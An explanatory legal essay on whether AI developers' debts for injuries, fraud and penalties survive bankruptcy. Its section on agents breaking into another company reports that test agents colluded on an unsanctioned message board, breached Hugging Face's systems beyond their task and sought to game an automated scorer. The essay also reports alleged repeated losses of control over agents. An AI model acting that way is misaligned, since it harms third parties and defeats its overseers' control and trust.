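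Bruce Markell, a law professor and former bankruptcy judge, said in Bloomberg Law's *Alex Jones Loses, Cardi B Wins on Flip Sides of Bankruptcy Law* that a state judgment may not automatically become a debt that survives bankruptcy. The jury's finding in the case of BenShot, the maker of the bullet glasses, may fall short of what *Geiger* requires because it covered intentional disregard of BenShot's rights as well as malice. Someone can disregard a competitor's rights without intending to injure it.

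People suing an AI developer therefore face an awkward choice between claiming negligence and claiming intent. Negligence is easier to prove, and a developer's liability insurance is much more likely to cover it, but a negligence verdict establishes only a dischargeable debt. The plaintiffs may still be able to offer new evidence of intent in the bankruptcy court, since the Supreme Court has let creditors do something similar with fraud. Norberg cites *Archer v. Warner* (2003), in which a debt could survive bankruptcy as a fraud debt although the parties had settled the fraud claim. That would mean a second trial, possibly years after the first, so plaintiffs with good evidence of intent do better to ask the first jury for a separate finding on intent.

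### How a company can intend an injury

Jones concerned one person's state of mind, but a company acts through its employees. The law normally attributes to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work. If a startup's chief executive orders an AI agent to wipe a competitor's servers, the company clearly intended the injury.

The case is harder when a junior employee does the same thing alone. The company may well be liable under the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit on the job, but § 523(a)(6) requires an injury "by the debtor". In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a woman could not discharge a debt for her business partner's fraud, although she had no part in it. That ruling does not extend easily to § 523(a)(6), because the fraud exception does not specify who must have committed the fraud. Norberg thinks the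 ruling was wrong even for fraud, because an innocent partner's debt is hard to distinguish from an ordinary negligence debt.

A court could take "by the debtor" to mean either an injury that the company's managers intended or approved, or one that any employee intended while acting for the company. The first reading fits the words better. It would also treat a company roughly like a human employer, who has not personally injured anyone when a clerk deliberately harms someone without the employer's approval.

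The facts needed to predict a harm may also be split among employees. Suppose a safety engineer knows that a model encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and a product manager knows that next month's launch will bring 50 million conversations. Together they could predict 50 such conversations, but neither has seen the other's number. Does the company know that these conversations will happen?

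Courts in other fields have disagreed about whether a company can be held to know what its employees knew only collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's repeated withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made with several smaller checks. The First Circuit let the jury add together what separate employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit rejected this approach. It feared that combining innocent pieces of knowledge could punish a company for knowing wrongdoing when nobody there knew of the wrong.

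The D.C. Circuit's position is more convincing for willful injury. Adding facts together can show what a company could have worked out, which is a good reason to call it negligent. But a company intends an injury only if somebody there reached the conclusion and went ahead anyway. The question matters less under the Fifth Circuit's objective test, which can be met even if nobody in the company drew the right conclusion.

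If only actual belief counts, a developer subject to the Ninth Circuit's test is better protected when its engineers never run a safety test, or never send the result to anyone who can act on it. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. An exception that depends on belief makes this problem somewhat worse, since a written warning may be the best evidence against the person who received it. But a founder's order not to look for risks is also some evidence of what the founder expected staff to find.

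Another question is whether an AI system's own aims could count as the company's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, software has no intent for the law to attribute to anyone. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill under which a court would presume that an AI system had whatever mental state the tort requires, unless the developer proved otherwise. That would help injured people win damages, but it probably would not help them in bankruptcy, because a presumption about the software's state of mind does not prove that the debtor intended anything.

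### When only the number of victims is certain

A developer with many users can be nearly sure that its product will hurt some of them without knowing which. Those injuries seem to be intentional under the ordinary definition, since the developer goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) defines intent to include knowledge that a consequence is substantially certain, but its commentary would limit that test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. A company that builds a skyscraper can predict that some workers will get hurt, and a knife maker knows that some customers will cut themselves. Under the Restatement, neither intends those injuries.

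Some limit of this kind is necessary, because otherwise a developer with enough users would be treated as intending harm even if the risk to each user were tiny. Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms 1 in 10 million of them a year, or 10 expected victims, while another has 2,000 users and seriously harms 1 in 1,000, or two expected victims. If each user's risk is independent, the large developer can be more than 99.99% sure of hurting somebody, and the small one about 86% sure. The large developer would therefore be more likely to count as having "intended" its injuries, although its product is 10,000 times safer for each user.

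The text of § 523(a)(6) also supports the limit. It refers to a debt for an injury to "another entity", so a court has to consider each creditor's injury separately. A developer can truthfully say that it expected ten people to be hurt but had no reason to expect that a particular creditor would be among them.

The opposing argument is that a victim's anonymity should not make harming them more forgivable. For example, a person who leaves a poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf does not know who will drink it, although this person wants somebody to drink it, so the example does not depend on statistics. Ginsburg's description of unintended injuries, as those the debtor neither desired nor in fact anticipated, also seems to leave out injuries that a company had forecast. The law professor Kenneth Simons, however, argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowingly running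 a large activity that will hurt someone is usually less culpable than knowingly hurting an identified person, partly because almost every useful large activity hurts someone.

Bankruptcy courts seem to have had few chances to decide the point, since individual debtors rarely injure thousands of people. They will probably follow the Restatement, because *Geiger* ties the exception to the traditional intentional torts and repeats the old rule that courts should confine exceptions to those Congress plainly expressed.

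However, the limit protects AI developers less than it protects knife makers. A knife maker never learns who is about to cut a finger. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can read the conversations, and it may have software that flags the accounts of people in crisis. Once it knows which users are in danger, it has more than a statistical prediction that some users will be hurt.

### Releasing a model after bad test results

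Suppose a startup's tests show that its companion chatbot encourages self-harm, and that this is likely to seriously injure about 1 in 200,000 users a month. With 2 million users, the startup should expect about 10 victims a month. A fix would take three months. The managers read the test report and release the chatbot anyway.

Those debts would very probably be discharged in every circuit. The managers did not want anyone hurt and could not tell who would be, and each injury also depended on a long series of private conversations. A jury might well call the release reckless and award punitive damages, but *Geiger* holds that recklessness isn't enough to prevent discharge. The objective test would not help the victims, because injury to any one of them was very unlikely.

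The accusations in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI come close to alleging intent but fall short of it. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If Florida proved all of that, it would have shown that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous, but not that anyone there believed a particular user was substantially certain to be hurt.

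A high enough rate of harm in a small enough group would change the result. If a dosing tool gave a lethal dose in 29 of 30 simulated cases, and a clinic's managers then used it unsupervised on 30 real patients, a court could easily find that they intended the deaths.

### Removing a safeguard to raise use

Now suppose the startup has a filter that ends a conversation and shows a crisis line when a user describes a plan for suicide. The head of growth wants to remove it because it annoys users. The safety team tells the chief executive in writing that the filter was triggered by 60 users last month, lists their accounts, and predicts that about two of them will die without it. The chief executive removes the filter to increase usage, and two of the 60 die.

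The families' case is much stronger here. The chief executive had all the relevant facts, so there is no need to combine what different employees knew. Seeking revenue is no defense, since Jercich was only after money too. The comparison with Geiger also favors the families up to a point. Geiger removed his patient's protection when he canceled the transfer and stopped the antibiotics, but he believed the danger had passed, whereas the chief executive had a written warning that it had not.

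Two deaths among 60 people means a risk of about 3% for each person, which is far from substantial certainty. The families would do better to rely on the Restatement's rule for a small class of potential victims. The company knew exactly who the 60 people were, and if the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would die was about 87%. They did not live in one localized area, as the Restatement requires, but that condition makes little sense for an online service with a list of accounts. It is doubtful, however, that an 87% chance amounts to substantial certainty.

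A court would probably still discharge the debts, mainly because under *Geiger* judges must read the exception narrowly. But this is the closest of the four cases, and a founder facing that memo at trial would have good reason to settle. The court would likely refuse to discharge them if the staff had warned that one named user had set a date and that the filter was the only thing stopping her.

### Agents that break into another company

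In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in isolation from the internet and from each other. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

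Two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research then examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how that scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

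If employees had done this, the fact that they knew they were exceeding their instructions would be strong evidence of intent, at least their own. With software, the same evidence proves little about the developer's intent. If anything, it suggests that the developer did not want the break-in, since the agents had to get around its restrictions to carry it out.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, deliberately left out protections that its public models have, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company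 out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is mostly asking for court orders and penalties, which other parts of bankruptcy law govern. Hugging Face would be the creditor with an injury debt, but the exception would not help it because OpenAI is far too large for subchapter V. The example here is therefore a hypothetical startup with the same record, in a circuit that applies the exception to small companies, and a victim with $20 million in losses.

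Bankruptcy would release the startup from that debt. California's allegations, if true, describe serious carelessness and perhaps recklessness. "Foreseeable" is a negligence term, and "ignored or missed" has the same flaw as the wording that held up $323 million in the Jones case, because a company can miss a warning without intending any harm. The 80 earlier incidents might make another loss of control nearly certain, but not an injury to any particular company. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let negligence claims proceed when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, even without further evidence that the developer was careless. That would make it easier for the victim to win the $20 million, but the debt would still be for negligence.

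The injury could still become willful if the startup's managers learned of it while it was happening and let it continue. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. If a manager had noticed it on the first evening, identified the victim, and let the agents continue because the data were interesting, the damage from that evening on could be willful. OpenAI says it didn't know of the attack until Hugging Face told it.

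### Selling a tool for a harmful purpose

Finally, suppose a startup builds an agent that breaks into companies' networks and locks their files until they pay. It advertises the agent to criminals and takes 20% of each ransom. A buyer uses it against a hospital, which loses $8 million.

This debt should survive bankruptcy. The startup earns nothing unless somebody is injured, so it wants the injury to happen. It does not matter that the startup had never heard of the hospital, because the Restatement's limit on unknown victims applies only to people who know that harm will follow but do not act in order to cause it.

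The startup's best defense is that the buyer, not "the debtor", injured the hospital. That might work for a company that only supplied a tool and ignored how it was used. It is weak for a startup that shares the ransom, because conspiracy law would make it liable for a plan it joined with the intent to injure. The defense is weaker still if the startup also runs the agent on its own servers, because its own system then carries out the attack.

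The hospital's case gets weaker as the startup's involvement in the crime decreases. If the startup charges a flat fee of $500, it no longer profits from each attack, and the hospital would have to prove purpose from the advertising and the customer list. If the startup sells the same software to security teams that test their own networks, and a criminal gets a copy, the startup has at most been careless about its customers. The hospital would then share in the bankruptcy like any other unsecured creditor, and the rest of its claim would be discharged.

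## Fraud, fines and penalties

Debts for fraud are another exception to discharge. A creditor who cannot prove that a developer intended to injure anyone may find it easier to prove that the developer lied about its product's safety. Fines are also an exception. Both exceptions are on the list that mostly covers individuals, but in 2005 Congress extended part of the fraud exception to reorganizing corporations, mainly to benefit governments.

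### Money obtained by a lie

Under 11 U.S.C. § 523(a)(2)(A), a debt survives bankruptcy if it is for money, property, services or credit that the debtor "obtained by" fraud or a similar deception. Judge Engelmayer's opinion in *In re Fusion Connect, Inc.* (2021) lists the elements that courts take from the common law: a false representation, a guilty state of mind, reliance and harm.

An honest mistake about safety is not fraud. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a statement is also fraudulent if the speaker knows they lack the basis they claim for it. A founder who says "we tested this on 10,000 cases" after testing it on none has committed fraud, even if they sincerely believe the product is safe. The buyer's reliance only has to be justifiable, so a hospital would not normally have to repeat the tests.

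In *Cohen v. de la Cruz* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception covers any liability that arises from money obtained by fraud, even though the word "obtained" seems to limit it to what the liar received. A landlord in Hoboken, New Jersey, had charged tenants $31,382.50 more than the local rent control law allowed. The bankruptcy court found actual fraud and awarded the tenants triple damages of $94,147.50, plus lawyers' fees, under the state's consumer fraud law. The landlord argued that only the excess rent should survive his bankruptcy, but the Court held that the whole debt survived.

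The Court was also concerned about losses much larger than the price paid. A roofer who lies about the grade of shingles may cause water damage that costs far more than the roof. The federal government gave the example of a supplier who gets $5,000 for steel bolts by falsely claiming they are fit for aircraft. The bolts then cause the crash of an airplane worth millions. On the landlord's reading, the supplier could discharge all liability above $5,000.

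### Who can rely on a false safety statement

Suppose a startup sells a hospital a drug-dosing tool for $400,000 after lying about the tool's test results. The tool gives wrong doses, and the hospital pays its patients $9 million in settlements. Because the hospital relied on the lie and paid the startup, under *Cohen* the startup's liability for the whole $9 million should survive bankruptcy wherever the fraud exception applies.

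The patients would have a weaker case if they sued the startup themselves, because they never saw the test results and paid the startup nothing. They could argue that *Cohen* covers "any" liability arising from the hospital's $400,000, and Engelmayer's opinion helps them because it holds that the creditor need not be the person deceived. But the patients' claims arise from a defective tool and would exist even if the startup had given the tool away and never mentioned testing, so a court would probably discharge them. A company would have an even weaker case if the startup's AI agent had damaged its network and it had never heard of the startup.

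For consumer chatbots, whether the debt survives bankruptcy may depend on whether the victim had a paid account. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, knowing that it isn't, and a mother who has read the advertisement pays $10 a month for her son's account. If the chatbot contributes to his death, her claim resembles the aircraft bolts case, because the company obtained a small payment by lying and an enormous loss followed. A mother who relied on the same advertisement but used the free version would have a harder case, because the company obtained no money from her. She might argue that it obtained her son's data, but it is unclear whether a court would treat that as property. A $10 monthly fee seems a poor reason to treat the two debts differently, but the wording of the exception suggests that result.

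Investors can also use the fraud exception if a lie about safety persuaded them to invest. But if the lie concerns the financial condition of the debtor or an insider, § 523(a)(2)(B) preserves the debt only if the statement was in writing and the creditor reasonably relied on it. A founder may therefore discharge a debt that arose from a spoken lie about the company's bank balance, but may not if the lie was about a safety test. In *Lamar, Archer & Cofrin v. Appling* (2018), Justice Sotomayor explained that Congress was trying to prevent both debtors and creditors from misusing statements about financial condition. For founders and other individuals, § 523(a)(19) separately preserves debts for violations of securities law.

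### Debts that the parties have settled

Most injury and fraud lawsuits end in a settlement, and the defendant usually admits nothing. If a settlement replaced the fraud claim with an ordinary contract debt, a dishonest developer could settle, pay one installment and file for bankruptcy to avoid paying the rest.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Archer v. Warner* (2003) rules this out. The Warners sold a manufacturing company to the Archers, who sued them for fraud and settled for $300,000, less certain expenses. The Warners paid $200,000, signed a promissory note for the other $100,000 and missed the first payment on it. The Archers had released every other claim against them, and the settlement described the money as compensation for emotional distress and similar injuries.

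The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Archers could still try to prove that the $100,000 debt arose from fraud. Justice Thomas dissented because he thought the release had broken the link between the fraud and the note. Under the ruling, the creditor must still prove to a bankruptcy judge, perhaps years later, a fraud that nobody admitted. The Court did not decide whether the parties can agree in a settlement to close the question of fraud. When a developer settles with families, its lawyers have good reason to ask for such a term and the families to refuse it.

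### Fines and penalties

Under Section 523(a)(7), a fine, penalty or forfeiture survives bankruptcy if it is payable to a government, is for the government's benefit, and "is not compensation for actual pecuniary loss". The section does not cover some tax penalties. The government does not have to prove fraud or intent, and the short deadline for fraud and willful injury claims does not apply.

The exception for penalties owed to a government does not cover compensation for the government's losses. Suppose a founder owes a state $2 million as a penalty for ignoring a safety order and $3 million to reimburse the state for restoring computer systems that the founder's AI agent damaged. After bankruptcy, the founder still owes the $2 million but, unless another exception applies, not the $3 million. The exception also does not cover punitive damages that a jury awards to a family, because the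 family is not a government. Those damages survive bankruptcy only if the underlying debt is for fraud or for willful and malicious injury.

Section 523(a)(7) does not apply to a company in an ordinary Chapter 11 reorganization, but it could apply to one in subchapter V in the three circuits that hold companies to section 523(a)'s list of nondischargeable debts.

### The exception that binds reorganized corporations

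Under § 1141(d)(6)(A), a corporation that reorganizes still owes debts of the kind described in the fraud exception if they are owed to a domestic government. It also still owes debts to a person that result from a lawsuit under the False Claims Act (the federal law against cheating the government) or a similar state law. Section 1141(d)(6)(B) adds taxes and customs duties that the corporation fraudulently evaded.

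In the case that did most to define the first two debts, two former employees of a parts supplier alleged that the aircraft manufacturer Hawker Beechcraft had made false certifications to the government about the supplier's components for military aircraft. They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. They sought about $2.3 billion in tripled damages, plus $11,000 for each of 347 alleged violations. Hawker then filed under Chapter 11, and the bankruptcy court held that the whistleblowers had missed the 60-day deadline for asking it to preserve the debt.

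Judge Castel (2014), in *United States of America et al v. Hawker Beechcraft Corporation*, reversed that part of the ruling. He held that § 1141(d)(6) borrows only the description of a fraud debt from § 523(a)(2), not the deadline, so the government or a whistleblower can raise the exception even after the court has confirmed the plan. He also read the two kinds of debt as independent, so a debt owed to a whistleblower need not meet the test for fraud. That may matter because False Claims Act liability can rest on reckless disregard of the truth. Castel did not decide whether the bankruptcy court was right to hold that only the whistleblowers' legal fees and expenses were owed to them personally.

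This exception poses the greatest risk to AI developers that sell to governments. Suppose a federal agency pays $20 million for a model that the developer falsely certified had passed safety tests, and the model is worthless to the agency. The debt would be triple the loss, or $60 million, and all of it would survive reorganization if the agency proved actual fraud. A private hospital chain that lost $20 million because of the same lie would have to accept whatever the reorganization plan offered. It would get about $4.7 million at the 23.7 cents on the dollar that the invented developer's reorganization could pay.

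Courts disagree about whether bankruptcy discharges a penalty for deceiving the public when the government itself lost no money. In *Fusion Connect*, telemarketers for the phone company Birch had lied to persuade customers to switch, and Birch had billed people for services they did not want. Birch agreed to refund at least $1.9 million and pay the Federal Communications Commission a $4.2 million penalty. Fusion then merged with Birch's parent, took on the debt and filed under Chapter 11 with $2.1 million of the penalty still unpaid. The bankruptcy court discharged that amount because Birch had not deceived the government. Judge Engelmayer reversed, reasoning from *Cohen* that the penalty arose from money Birch had obtained by fraud and that it did not matter who the victims were.

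A Delaware bankruptcy court had taken the opposite view in 2018 in the case of TK Holdings, the American arm of the airbag maker Takata. That decision is weak authority because the court later vacated it on other grounds and, as Engelmayer noted, it did not cite *Cohen*. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind courts in Delaware, had held in *Bocchino* (2015) that a debt to the Securities and Exchange Commission can survive an individual's bankruptcy even if the person defrauded investors rather than the agency. Engelmayer's reading seems more likely to prevail.

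Not every penalty counts as a fraud debt. In *Exide* (2020), a federal court in Delaware discharged a local regulator's claim against a battery recycler for more than $38 million in air pollution penalties, because the rules the company had broken had nothing to do with deceit. In 2021 a Delaware bankruptcy court likewise ruled that the drugmaker Mallinckrodt could discharge a city's antitrust claims because they did not "sound in fraud", according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. A reorganized developer can therefore discharge a penalty for dangerous conduct much more easily than one for lying to its customers.

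### Criminal fines and restitution

Under 18 U.S.C. § 3613(e), no discharge under any chapter of the Bankruptcy Code releases a debtor from a federal criminal fine. Section 3613(f) makes the same enforcement provisions available for restitution, the money a criminal court orders an offender to pay victims.

Neither subsection is limited to individuals, and federal courts can fine companies and order them to pay restitution. A convicted developer should therefore still owe any fine and restitution after an ordinary reorganization. The developer's best counterargument is that the Bankruptcy Code's own exception for federal restitution, § 523(a)(13), applies only to individuals. But that narrower exception does not cancel a broader rule in another statute, and § 3613(e) refers to "any chapter" of the Code.

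Restitution is therefore one of the few ways private victims of a large developer could collect in full after it reorganizes. It covers losses such as medical bills, lost income and damaged property, but generally not pain and suffering. It requires a conviction. Prosecutors could charge wire fraud if a company lied about safety to win customers, but a company that merely lost control of its agents would probably lack the intent that the main federal hacking offenses require. Section 3613 does not cover state criminal fines, which a reorganized company could discharge unless they arose from fraud.

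### Penalties under AI and consumer laws

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the Act, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

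New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. Both laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These penalties alone are very unlikely to bankrupt a developer of that size.

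A reorganized developer would not owe a penalty for a missing document or for failing to follow its framework, since it obtained no money by fraud. A penalty for a false safety statement is harder to classify. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, and California has a similar exemption. An honest but unreasonable statement can therefore break either law without being actual fraud. For the penalty to survive the reorganization, the state would have to show actual fraud, and also that the lie brought in money and that the people who paid relied on it and lost something.

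Consumer protection law can produce much larger totals. In its November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face break-in, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, plus restitution and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 subscribers, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant.

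California also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators. If a court found that a developer had done this and the developer then reorganized, a verdict under the Unfair Competition Law might not establish fraud for bankruptcy purposes. That law prohibits business practices that are likely to deceive the public, even if nobody proves that a particular customer was deceived. To establish fraud, the state would have to show that customers paid because of the false assurances and were worse off for it. Birch's customers had bills for services they never wanted, but it is harder to say what subscribers lost if their chatbot worked as usual while a different model attacked another company.

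| Debt | Maximum | Would a reorganized developer still owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: missing document or broken framework | $1m per violation | No |
| SB 53: false safety statement | $1m per violation | Only if it was actual fraud that brought in money |
| RAISE Act: missing document | $1m, then $3m | No |
| RAISE Act: false safety statement | $1m, then $3m | Only if it was actual fraud that brought in money |
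| Unfair Competition Law: careless or unlawful practice | $2,500 per violation | No |
| Unfair Competition Law: defrauding paying customers | $2,500 per violation | Probably |
| Federal criminal fine | Depends on the offense | Yes |

These answers concern only money. Court orders to change how a company operates follow different rules.

### Why penalties are paid last

In Chapter 7, § 726(a)(4) ranks penalties, punitive damages and multiplied damages behind ordinary claims, even if the government has a lien. If the Hoboken landlord had been a company in Chapter 7, the tenants' $31,382.50 would have ranked with its other unsecured debts, and the remaining $62,765 of their award would have ranked behind those debts.

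The reason is that a penalty paid by an insolvent company does not punish the people who ran it. The shareholders have already lost their money, so the penalty comes out of what other creditors would have received. If the invented developer's $600 million of punitive damages and penalties had ranked equally with its other unsecured debts, every unsecured creditor would have received about 10 cents on the dollar, and the victims' compensation would have fallen from $152.5 million to $101 million.

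The argument for paying creditors before fines and penalties is strongest for injured people, who never chose to take on the company's credit risk. Section 726(a)(4) gives the same protection to an unsecured lender that financed a reckless launch, although the argument is weaker there because the lender could have asked about safety first.

Section 1141(d)(6) has the opposite effect. In a 2005 article that Castel discusses, the law professor Ralph Brubaker objected that the section effectively gives the government priority and punishes innocent creditors for the company's wrongdoing. Castel thought this might be a sound criticism but wrote that "the statute is as it is written." Engelmayer had less sympathy for Fusion's creditors, who knew the penalty might survive. He also worried that if it did not survive, a fraudulent company could pass its penalties to a successor that was about to file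 for bankruptcy.

Brubaker's objection is strong when the creditors are victims. Suppose $100 million of the invented developer's penalties is a fraud penalty owed to a state. In Chapter 7 the state gets nothing. If the developer reorganizes instead, $280 million remains for unsecured creditors, but the company still owes the state $100 million. That leaves $180 million for the other creditors, the same amount they would have shared in Chapter 7. The state therefore takes the entire gain from keeping the business open. If the penalty were any larger, the victims would get less than in a liquidation, and any victim who voted no could block the plan. The state would then have to accept less than it was owed or collect nothing when the business closed.

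## Regulatory orders and injuries that come later

A discharge releases only debts, and a debt is liability on a claim, so a duty that is not a claim survives even an ordinary Chapter 11 reorganization. This matters for regulators' orders and for injuries that happen after the case to people nobody could have identified while it was open. But a person without a claim also gets no share of the bankruptcy estate.

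### What regulators can do during the case

Section 362(b)(4) lets governments keep using their "police and regulatory power" despite the automatic stay. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2020) interpreted this exception when Pennsylvania wanted to continue suing the gas producer Chesapeake. According to the House report on the 1978 law, the exception covers suits to stop violations of consumer protection and safety laws, and even suits to determine the damages for a violation. A state can therefore have a court set the amount owed, but must wait to collect it. Congress created the exception partly because a bankruptcy stay had prevented Maine from closing a plant that was polluting a river.

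Whether the exception applies depends on whether the state is acting as a regulator or like any other creditor, and Mayer Brown's *Regulator or Creditor* (2020) warns that the distinction is not always clear. A state can act in both roles in a single lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general sued a solar company that later went bankrupt, and in *In re NM Solar Group, Inc*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico let some counts continue and stayed others. An attorney general suing a bankrupt chatbot developer could probably keep seeking an order requiring age checks, while a count that only sought refunds for particular customers might have to wait. A parent seeking the same order would also have to wait, because the exception covers only governments.

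Under 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), a trustee or debtor in possession must also "manage and operate" the property according to valid state laws, just as its owner would have to. A developer that keeps its chatbot running during Chapter 11 must therefore still follow consumer protection and AI safety rules. It is less clear how far § 959(b) binds a trustee who is only selling the company's assets.

### When an order becomes a debt

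A regulatory order also survives the discharge unless it is a claim. Under § 101(5)(B), it is a claim if the breach it remedies "gives rise to a right to payment". The main cases are about pollution.

William Kovacs, the debtor in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), was the chief executive of a company that ran a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. He had settled a pollution suit by agreeing to stop polluting, bring in no more waste, remove some of the existing waste and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. When he did not comply, a state court appointed a receiver to take over the site and his other assets and do the cleanup. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy, and Ohio tried to find out what he was earning so it could take part of his future income.

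The Court held unanimously that Kovacs could discharge the cleanup duty. With the receiver in control, he could no longer clean up the site himself, and Ohio's lawyer conceded that the state wanted only money from him. But the Court did not decide what would have happened if Kovacs had filed before the receiver took over, and it did not release him from the order against further pollution. It added that whoever had the site next would have to obey Ohio's environmental laws.

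Apex Oil later sought the same result without a receiver. Millions of gallons of oil lay under Hartford, Illinois, where a corporate predecessor of Apex had owned a refinery, and fumes were rising into people's houses. Apex no longer refined oil, so it would have to hire another company for the cleanup, at an estimated cost of $150 million. Apex, which had been through Chapter 11 in the 1980s, argued that an order it could obey only by spending money was really a debt.

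The Seventh Circuit disagreed. In *United States of America v. Apex Oil Company, Inc* (2009), Judge Posner read § 101(5)(B) as covering an order only if its holder can get a money judgment when the order proves impossible to carry out. For example, someone who wins an order for the sale of a house has a claim, because they can usually get the house's value in money if the owner has already sold it to somebody else. The federal waste law behind the Apex order gave the government no right to payment, so the $150 million was only Apex's cost of complying. Almost every court order costs the defendant something, so on Apex's reading a bankruptcy could wipe out nearly all of them. The Sixth Circuit had sided with the debtor in a similar case, *United States v. Whizco* (1988). But most courts agree with Posner, and the Supreme Court let his ruling stand in October 2010, according to Mondaq's *Supreme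 Court Lets Stand Seventh Circuit Ruling on Discharging RCRA Cleanup Orders*.

Apex's best argument, which came from the law professors Douglas Baird and Thomas Jackson, was that if a $150 million duty survives bankruptcy, the company may have to liquidate, leaving nobody to do the work. Posner replied that Apex's rule would help the government in some cases and hurt it in others, and that the government apparently thought it was better off without the rule.

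An order that survives bankruptcy can leave less money for other creditors, including the victims. If the hypothetical developer reorganizes and obeying the order costs $90 million, the victims get about $161 million instead of $237 million. If the order costs more than $100 million, the victims would get more in a liquidation, provided the order did not also reduce the sale price.

In a liquidation, the state may prefer its order to count as a claim. Justice O'Connor pointed out in *Kovacs* that a liquidated corporation usually ceases to exist and has no later earnings to pay for a cleanup, so a claim may be the state's only way to reach the company's assets. She added that states could protect themselves by giving cleanup judgments lien status, so that the state would be paid before unsecured creditors.

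### Orders against an AI developer

Under *Apex*, a regulator's order is not a claim if the regulator could collect nothing except penalties for disobedience when the developer fails to obey. Such an order survives the developer's bankruptcy.

An order to withdraw a chatbot from the market easily survives bankruptcy. It may cost the developer all its revenue, but it gives nobody a right to payment, and it resembles the order against further pollution that *Kovacs* left in place.

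An order to add safeguards should survive as well, even if the work costs $30 million. A developer in the Sixth Circuit could cite *Whizco* to argue otherwise, especially if it had to hire an outside firm. But Posner saw no reason to treat paying a contractor differently from paying an employee, and he seems right. The state could still turn the order into a debt if it builds the safeguards itself and bills the developer, because it would then be asking for money, as Ohio was. The Second Circuit held in *Chateaugay* (1991) that the federal government's costs of responding to a pre-bankruptcy waste release were claims even if it had not yet spent the money.

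Regulators have already required companies to delete models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a 2022 Federal Trade Commission order requiring WW International and Kurbo to destroy any models or algorithms built with personal information that the Kurbo program collected from young children. The agency imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. Such an order should survive a bankruptcy discharge because it costs almost nothing to carry out and the agency receives no money in place of deletion.

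However, a deletion order can greatly reduce what creditors receive. If the model accounts for half of the invented developer's $300 million of assets, deleting it has the same effect as halving the sale price, which cuts what the victims get in a liquidation by five-sixths. An agency that orders deletion to protect the public may therefore leave the people already harmed with much less. This is a reason to consider whether deleting the unlawful data and retraining would be enough, though it does not justify keeping an unlawful model.

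Open weights (model files that anyone can download and run) are harder to deal with. A developer can stop distributing them, and an order to stop would survive bankruptcy. But the developer cannot recall copies from thousands of strangers' computers, just as the seller in Posner's example cannot hand over a house that now belongs to somebody else. If the law gave the state damages in place of the recall, the state would have a claim that the developer could discharge.

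An order to compensate users is a claim, whatever the court calls it. Posner notes that courts often order payment under names such as restitution or backpay, and that these debts can be discharged unless an exception applies. For a reorganized corporation, the exception would usually require proof of fraud under § 1141(d)(6), as with civil penalties.

Suppose a court orders a developer to provide two years of counseling to every teenager its chatbot harmed. The developer must perform a service, so under *Apex* the duty probably survives bankruptcy. If the order also lets each family take $5,000 in place of the counseling, each family has a right to payment, and the developer has a good argument that it can discharge the whole duty. The families could therefore lose the remedy because of a term that seems to favor them.

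### A trustee with dangerous weights
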